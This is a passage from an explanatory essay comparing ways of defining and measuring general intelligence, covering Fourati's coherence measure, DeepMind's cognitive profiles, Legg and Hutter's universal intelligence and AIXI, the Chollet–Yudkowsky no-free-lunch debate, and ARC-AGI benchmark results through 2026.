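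Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single kind of average by using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, r. You raise each score to the power r, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that average to the power 1/r. When r is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises uneven scores even more. For two scores of 100% and 25%, the three means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%.

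Fourati calculates this average for every r from −1 to 1 and takes the mean height of the resulting curve. He calls the result a measure of coherence, because a system with even abilities keeps a high score at every r, while an uneven system's score drops sharply as r decreases. GPT-5's score falls from the older total of 58% to 50% when r is 0.5, 16% when r is 0, and roughly zero at −0.5 and −1. Its coherence score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

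GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0%. It comes out at 16% because negative powers of zero are undefined, and Fourati avoids them by replacing every zero with one millionth of full marks. The size of this floor has a large effect on the results. With a floor of 1% of full marks, which would still be a very poor memory score, GPT-5's 24% becomes about 36%.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, while its coherence score would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. A jump that large is appropriate if memory really was the bottleneck, but it also means that the change in one of ten entries accounts for more than half of the successor's coherence score.

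As outside support for the 24% coherence score, Fourati points out that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the puzzles don't test long-term memory, which is the main reason the coherence score is low.

A better argument for strictness is that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, for example, and learning is not much use to someone who can't retain what they learn. But a strict rule gives absurd results for some people. A blind lawyer would score zero on visual processing. Her overall score could still be as high as 90% with the arithmetic mean, but it would be 0% with the geometric mean, and no sensible definition of general intelligence should produce that result. Both rules use only the ten scores, so neither accounts for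 whether a weakness severely impairs the other abilities.

The same problem occurs within each component. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is itself a weighted sum of scores on five skills, and the model scored zero on one of them, working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would lower its reasoning score to 19%, and an unweighted one to 5%.

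### Profiles instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the averaging problem by not giving an overall score. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

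One proposal is to test an AI system on private tasks that it can't have seen in training, and to give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of those adults the system beats in each cognitive faculty.

The profiles they have published so far are of hypothetical systems. They say good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly announced a public competition to build such tests (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

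Dropping the total only postpones the question of how to combine the scores, since people will still want to know whether a given profile amounts to AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind humans in any one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. In effect, they judge a system by its lowest score, which is the strictest rule available.

The test is also stricter than it sounds. Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is said to show that a system can match at least half the people in the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the half it beats differs from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but it must be well short of half, which means most adults would fail the test.

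### Who picks the tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything precisely, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed allowance of time or tools. Humans aren't fully general either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine.

Borrowing the list of domains from psychology partly addresses this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with using a source they can't revise, which keeps them from dropping whichever ability a favoured system lacks. But it adds that they still decide a good deal, including how to adapt the human tests and how to weight and combine the results.

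That discretion can change a model's score considerably, as in the case of memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and several kinds of movement, and they split long-term storage and retrieval, which the paper lists as a single ability, into two. Merging the two and averaging GPT-5's 0% for storage with its 40% for retrieval removes the zero, which raises the model's score on Fourati's measure from 24% to about 55% even though its answers are the same.

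A different list of tests can give a very different result. Fourati applies the same formula to 17 popular AI benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and gets 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, against an ordinary average of about 72%. The two numbers are close because Gemini 3 Pro fails none of the 17 completely, but the benchmarks don't test whether it can remember something from one day to the next. Fourati acknowledges that no such percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

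### Are human abilities the right list?

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because people who do well on it usually have other abilities too. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has the working memory to follow a complicated argument. Psychologists established such links by testing people, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that their work can't show whether the same test measures the same thing in a machine.

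The frameworks differ, for example, in how they treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, in line with the human model. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, since a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Moving an AI model to faster chips could therefore raise its general intelligence score under the first framework without changing its cognitive profile under the second.

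A list of human abilities can also leave out what machines do differently. Language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Burnell and colleagues expect to find more abilities that don't fit their list, and suspect that some human abilities may not matter for machines.

A list of tasks that people can do is the right place to start when judging whether a machine could replace a person or work alongside one. But as a measure of general capability that doesn't refer to people, it will underrate machines that are good at things nobody thought to test.

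### Could a bundle of narrow tools pass?

A company could build a thousand separate programs, one for each office task, and add a switchboard that sends each request to the right one. From the outside, this system would be indistinguishable from the Clerk. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* objects to breadth definitions because a large enough collection of narrow abilities could come close to satisfying them without amounting to general intelligence.

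Someone who holds an economic definition can accept that a switchboard routing requests to a thousand narrow programs is general. An employer who needs invoices reconciled has no reason to care whether one program does it or a thousand. Anyone who thinks "general" should mean more than that can set tasks the builders didn't anticipate, because the switchboard has no program for a new kind of request. This is a good reason for Burnell and colleagues to want private tests, and for Morris and colleagues to require that a general system can learn new skills.

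It is only a partial remedy, because *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also points out that sufficiently broad training can imitate learning. A model that has seen ten thousand kinds of form may handle a "new" one without learning anything. Ruling that out requires knowing what the system had seen before, which a count of passed tasks doesn't show.

Researchers also differ on which tools to count as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think that some workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", create a brittle illusion of generality. One is to paste an entire project into a model's working memory because it can't store anything for longer. Another is to have it search the web because it can't reliably recall what it knows. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate a model from the software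 around it. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator, and that a test of memory for historical facts becomes a test of searching if the system can look things up.

Suppose GPT-5 could pass 30% of the memory tests when given a file that it can write to and reread in later sessions. Its coherence score would be about 55% if the examiner counted results obtained with the file, and would stay at 24% otherwise.

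## Universal intelligence and the choice of which tasks count

A score in bits doesn't measure breadth, and a breadth score depends on which tasks its designer chose. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to solve both problems. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and made the range as wide as they reasonably could by including every environment that a computer could simulate. This seems to remove the need to choose which tasks count.

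Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies on one absolute scale. An IQ score wouldn't work because it compares a person with other people, and the population of machines keeps changing as technology improves.

### How the measure works

The agent and the environment take turns, and every reward is between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps track of the results will eventually do better than one who always guesses one.

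The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of how well it does in each environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of computable environments, the ones whose probabilities a program could calculate.
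- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Computable environments can still involve chance, because the definition only requires that a program can calculate the probabilities. A program can easily calculate that each flip of a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though no short program will reproduce a long run of real flips.

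If agents are scored by their total reward, their ranking can depend on how long they run. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 in every round, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, but then the ranking depends on the discount rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so how reward is spread over time is part of each environment's definition.

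The weights favour simple environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

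A sensible guess can still end badly. Suppose a stranger points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and you get the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but on that note the stranger shoots anyone who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Summing performance over many environments keeps this kind of luck from having much effect on the total.

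In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) questioned the preference for short programs. Occam's razor favours short answers, but here the programs define the tasks, and longer programs tend to define harder tasks, which arguably should count for more. He also recognised that longer programs can't always be given more weight, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero.

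### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI, from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi). The measure grew out of an ordering of agents that put AIXI at the top.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with simpler environments starting out more probable. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that better predicted the observation become more probable. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action's expected reward already includes later gains from the information it provides. Because AIXI's starting probabilities match the weights in the formula for Υ, maximising its expected reward is the same as maximising Υ.

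No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can even converge on AIXI's choices, however long it runs. It also showed that a program can converge on the choices of an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible.

AIXI would also be of little use on its first day. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, while Google's self-driving system starts with a great deal. The natural reply, given by Genewein and colleagues, is that AIXI is a method of learning. A fair comparison would be with an untrained network and its training procedure, or with the finished system once AIXI has been given the same training data.

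### The reference machine

Suppose there were only three environments, chip layout, invoices and travel booking, with programs one, two and three bits long, though real programs would be far longer. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The Specialist earns 1 for chip layout and 0 for the other two, so it scores 0.5. If the Clerk is given some training in chip layout, so that it earns 0.5 in all three, it scores half of 7/8, or 0.4375, which is less than the Specialist.

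If we reverse the weights, so that chip layout takes three bits and travel booking takes one, the Specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the Clerk's stays at 0.4375, even though neither system has changed.

A different reference machine can have this effect. Reference machines differ as programming languages do. An environment that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command might take a thousand in another. But any universal machine can run a translator for another's programs, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a translator, whatever the environment. Hibbard reports that Legg and Hutter took this limit as a reason to simply pick a machine, while warning that the choice could affect how agents compare.

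But changing K by a constant number of bits changes the weight by a constant factor. A 100-bit translator, about as long as a dozen characters of text, allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can let one environment dominate the measure. His example is a machine that computes a favoured environment from the one-digit program "1", while the program for every other environment starts with a long row of zeros. The favoured environment then has a weight of exactly 1/2, and with about ten zeros the others have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. If the favoured environment is chip layout, the Specialist scores about 0.5 and the Clerk about 0.25. The measure still includes every computable environment, but the score depends almost entirely on chip layout.

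Hutter himself later helped to prove an even more damaging result. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment with a trap. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves like an ordinary mixture of all the others. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is zero from then on.

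An AIXI built on that machine does nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing. It never learns from experience that the trap isn't there, because the world with the trap and the world without it look the same until the agent acts. So an AIXI built on one machine can score as close as you like to the minimum on a measure built on another. Any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can also score as close as you like to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

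For pure prediction, the choice of machine is fairly harmless because a bad one adds only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that acts may never collect the evidence that its starting assumptions were wrong.

The obvious objection is that these machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by asking which universal machines would turn up most often if they simulated one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones. The process never settles down, so it doesn't identify any. You could instead ban any machine that needs a long translator to or from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. The ban also may not exclude rigged machines. If the agent in the trap abandons its habit only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward,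 the rigged machine needs just ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

Some reference machines may still be better choices than others, but the formula can't rank the Specialist against the Clerk until someone picks one, which means deciding how much each task counts. However, if one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, any machine will rank it at least as high.

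Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with built-in arithmetic and limits on how short or long a program can be. He acknowledged that including arithmetic favours environments that resemble the physical world, and thought that a useful measure had to base its weights on our world in some way. This still involves choosing tasks, but the choice is explicit and harder to rig than a free choice of machine.

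Another way to avoid choosing weights for tasks is to use a measure that doesn't average across them. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes a game in which a predictor tries to match each 0 or 1 that an opponent chooses, while the opponent tries to be unpredictable. A predictor beats an opponent if it is always right from some point on. Its intelligence depends on how much computing time its opponents can have with the predictor still beating all of them. The measure needs a scale for how fast computing times grow, and Alexander and Hibbard call the original choice of scale "somewhat arbitrary". They also admit that an agent could be excellent at this game and poor at other things.

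### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997) shows that every method performs the same as blind guessing if all environments get equal weight, even though that weighting might look neutral. A commenter cited the theorem against goal-complete agents.

For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. Two of them start with two heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so any prediction made after two heads is right for one and wrong for the other. Every other prediction is also right for half of the sequences still possible when it is made, so any predictor averages one and a half correct guesses out of three across the eight sequences.

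Hibbard proved a similar result for agents. His environments have a finite number of states and never return to one they have left, and all environments of the same size count equally. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because the past carries no information about the future. Legg and Hutter's weights avoid this tie by favouring environments that short programs can generate, which have patterns an agent can learn.

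### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017, Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem against Good's argument in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He reasoned that if no method beats chance across all possible problems, general intelligence does not exist, and a problem-solver can only be good at particular problems. In his view, AI systems at the time were good at narrow tasks such as Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body.

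From this he concluded that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human abilities, and people with extremely high IQs rarely have extreme power over the world. No individual human can build an AI greater than a human, because that takes a civilisation, and Chollet thought a future AI would be equally unable to build one greater than itself. Science already improves itself, since better tools lead to better tools, but he said it advances at a linear pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

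Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which his institute, MIRI, published. His main answer to the theorem is that the real world is highly structured. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row you should still put the chance of another at 50%, but in the real world you should put it higher.

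He makes the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That probability is 1/2 before any tosses. After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability of heads is about 2/3.

A fixed rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is right from the start if the coin does land heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule gets close within a couple of hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the predictions from Laplace's rule approach 7%, while the fixed rule still predicts 73%.

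A human is more general still than Laplace's rule. After eight heads and eight tails in strict alternation, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 9/18 chance of heads, the same as before the first toss, while a person would confidently expect heads. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor inside AIXI, above the human. It can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program generates. If the coin is fair, none of these general methods does much worse than blind guessing.

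His other replies generally ask why Chollet's argument wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees have bodies, environments and limits too. Evolution prepared neither humans nor octopuses to walk on the Moon, but only humans can do it. A person at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot. Learning a new task takes some experience, but not necessarily a lot. Even the cleverest people have brains of the same basic design as everyone else's, so we can learn little from them about what other designs could do.

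On civilisation, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game, and to a chess match in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He argues that people find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has grown exponentially. He accepts that science has recently progressed at a roughly linear rate, but blames human institutions. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps only fiftyfold, because their experiments would still take time.

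### What each side establishes

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. Chollet's premise is true, but an average over all possible problems is dominated by patternless ones that nobody will ever face. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) compares this to measuring physical fitness. If you tested people at random positions in the solar system, everyone would score zero, but the basketball player LeBron James would still learn to juggle faster than most of us.

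But Yudkowsky claims only that some problems are more general than others *relative to* the structured universe we live in. The reply doesn't show that generality is independent of the choice of problems. His ranking of predictors is convincing because each one does nearly as well as the one below it on the problems the lower one handles best, and far better on many others, so we hardly need to weight the problems to see which predictor is more general. The Specialist and the Clerk aren't related in this way, so we can't rank them just by observing that the world has structure.

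Chollet's inference has a second gap, which is that Good's argument does not require general intelligence to exist. It depends only on skill at designing machines, which is a particular problem. A theorem about average performance over all problems has no bearing on how fast a machine could improve at one of them.

The claims about bottlenecks are Chollet's better argument, because they would count against an explosion even if general intelligence existed. Yudkowsky shows that bottlenecks don't make an explosion impossible, which is enough to answer the claim in Chollet's title. He doesn't show that an explosion is likely, and says at the outset that he is only testing Chollet's arguments. AlphaGo Zero is an imperfect precedent, because a computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one immediately, whereas a laboratory experiment can't be sped up in the same way.

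Boaz Barak (2017), a computer scientist, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have had great influence, but thought Chollet was wrong about science, which has been accelerating because discoveries help people make further discoveries.

Another of Chollet's factual claims, that AI is specialised in "extremely narrow tasks", was fair in 2017 but no longer holds. Genewein and colleagues list what frontier models had done by 2026, including constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

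The same argument resumed in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that the no-free-lunch theorem limits any finite system in practice, but maintained that brains are still extremely general. This is close to Yudkowsky's answer, and it also leaves unspecified the range of tasks across which brains are "extremely general".

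### Back to human tasks

Legg and Hutter both returned to the question in 2026 in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, written with Genewein and others. They use the universal measure as a guide, in a way they call "not literal". It provides a continuous scale, with AGI some way up, superintelligence well above it and AIXI at the far end. Because the scale is continuous, they don't think the exact thresholds matter much. But they define AGI and superintelligence by human tasks, with the median person as the standard for AGI and large groups of experts as the standard for superintelligence.

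They were wise not to take the score literally. Suppose simulating a realistic office takes a million-bit program. Each such environment would then have a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), and even a billion of them would have a combined weight below 2^(−999,970). A system could go from hopeless to superhuman at every office job and its score would hardly change, unless it also improved in very simple environments. A reference machine with a description of human life built in could fix this, but choosing that machine would be an indirect way of choosing the tasks.

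Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, so the alternative is to include every task but give more weight to those of human interest. They note that a specialised system can beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

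Defining superintelligence by human performance has its own difficulty, because people perform better with better tools. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and asking it for help. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their imaginary experts to ten years and the technology of 2010. They considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could not improve its performance, but rejected this definition because it would be stricter and could suggest that people had become obsolete. Someone would still have to say which results were worth having.

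*The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) gives a formal definition in which "this system is an AGI" is undefined until you specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a resource budget. An AGI must then meet nine conditions under that distribution, including breadth and the ability to learn new tasks, combine skills, use tools and accurately estimate its chance of success.

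The first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one with all its probability on a task the system does well and the other with all its probability on a task it does badly. This is the extreme case of the three-environment example. The proof is valid, but nobody would test for *general* intelligence with a single task. It shows that the distribution can matter, but not how much the answer varies among distributions that a reasonable person might choose.

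The proof of another theorem doesn't support its conclusion that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose an AGI has to succeed on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on every task in the current distribution but fails at one outside it. Moving 1% of the probability to that task leaves the system with a 99% success rate, so it still passes. To make it fail, you have to move more than 5%. A tiny change is enough only if the system was barely passing, which is true of any test with a pass mark.

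*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that no computable procedure can certify every AGI correctly, and that plans for recursive improvement in which a system certifies itself are therefore ill-posed. The underlying mathematics is sound, since no program can correctly predict from code how every program will behave. But recursive improvement doesn't require a procedure that is right in every case. An AI system that helps to build its successor needs good evidence that the successor is better at the relevant work, which it can get by testing the successor on a sample of tasks.

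A simpler result in the same paper comes closest to what Legg and Hutter wanted, a verdict that doesn't depend on how much each task counts. The highest score a system can be guaranteed under every possible distribution over a finite list of tasks is its score on its worst task. By that standard, the Specialist and the Clerk both score zero on any list that includes both invoices and Go.

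## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks

Measures of optimisation power, breadth and universal intelligence all score what a system achieves, without deducting for built-in help. A chess program whose developers entered every good move would get the same credit as one that worked out the game from its rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that strong results, even on many tasks, do not show intelligence, because developers can produce them by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Two years earlier, he had used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. In 2019 he still thought intelligence was relative to some range of tasks, but he proposed a way to measure it.

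### How developers buy skill

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by giving it data. Chollet illustrates the use of data with a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game and a good move for each. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any such game, but it would never handle a situation very different from all the stored ones.

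OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, but a machine may play well without having learned. Chollet says that if an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

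A thousand skills cost more than one, but developers can buy those too, as the switchboard of separate office programs shows.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system receives examples of a task and feedback, and keeps revising its program. After training, the final program has to handle new situations without the learning system's help. For a game-playing neural network, the learning system is the training procedure and the skill program is the trained network.

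Leaving out some probabilities, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- Skill is how well the finished program does in new situations.
- Difficulty is how far the new situations go beyond the training. Take the shortest program that does the task well enough. Difficulty is the fraction of its information that you would still lack if you had the original system and the shortest program that was perfect in training.
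- Priors are the fraction of that information the system had before training.
- Experience is the useful information that each training example offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over all the examples and divided by the same total.

Chollet illustrates difficulty with points on a line. Suppose training shows that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails when the next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores both points and gives a new point the label of the nearest one gets it right. A system that only finds the shortest rule that fits its past experience will do well only on tasks with no difficulty in this sense.

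Suppose a quick learner and a slow learner both learn to process 90% of a new kind of customs form correctly. The task has a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, and each system started with a fifth of the information it needed. The quick learner absorbs nearly everything in each example, so its experience comes to 0.7. The slow learner misses most of what it sees and needs the same lesson many times. Each repeat counts again because the information is still new to it, so its experience comes to 8.8. The quick learner scores 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 0.5, and the slow learner scores 0.45 ÷ 9, or 0.05, although an exam would give them the same mark.

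Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real systems, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every task. The measure also requires choosing which tasks count, as Chollet acknowledges, calling the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". To compare two systems, their scores must be averaged over the same range, or a system that learned a single task very efficiently could outrank one that learned a thousand almost as efficiently.

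Under Chollet's formula, useful knowledge lowers the score. A surgeon may learn a new operation from one demonstration because she has twenty years of practice, but all the relevant parts of that practice lower her score. Most people would still call such quick learning intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right, and it is consistent with Chollet's aim, which is to offer a useful target for research, not the one true meaning of the word.

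### Wang and Ngo

The AI researcher Pei Wang has long defended a related definition, which he restated in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system, in this sense, has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. AIXI doesn't meet this definition because it needs unlimited computation. Chollet's formula accounts for the information a system uses but not for computing time or energy, though he suggests that other versions could include them.

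Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) draws a similar distinction between two ways of building AGI. In the task-based approach, developers train AI on each of a wide range of tasks. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a new design for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills and then does new tasks with little or no training on them, much as people can do calculus with brains that evolved in hunter-gatherers. Ngo thought the task-based approach could achieve a lot where data is plentiful, but would struggle with jobs like running a company, where feedback takes years and nobody can supply millions of examples.

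The two routes could produce systems with identical breadth scores. To tell them apart, you need tasks that the developers didn't see coming.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a set of such tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and require only what Chollet thinks people know from birth, including objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

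ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps. An average puzzle takes people about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of that skill may come from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of such puzzles, keep the solutions that prove correct and train on them. The paper suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not. While working on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green, which is the colour ARC uses for 3, although the prompt hadn't mentioned this.

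Models trained in very different ways can reach similar scores. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant reported that a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. Language models with similar scores are many times larger and were trained on much of the internet.

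Chollet's measure doesn't obviously favour either kind of system. The small model was trained on far less data, but its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it, and nearly everything it learned was relevant to the puzzles. Most of what a language model has learned has nothing to do with coloured grids, and the formula hardly penalises irrelevant knowledge.

### From puzzles to games

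ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has a few keys and, in some games, can also click on a cell. The player has to find out what these actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 20, the AI gets the square of 10/20, or 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more.

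ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person's score can be lower, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

At launch, no frontier model reached 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises ARC Prize's analysis of 160 attempts by two later models. ARC Prize found that the models often noticed what one action did but couldn't combine such facts into an understanding of the game. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5's prior knowledge misled it into treating a game about combining keys as Breakout, and it wasted its moves on that theory.

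Scores then rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup gives every model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises older material when the record gets too long.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
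| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and both November figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

### Did the setup supply the skill?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the gap between the two columns as a reason to discount the higher score. A harness is the software around a model, and it can supply skill. ARC Prize itself released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that humans had made, without learning anything.

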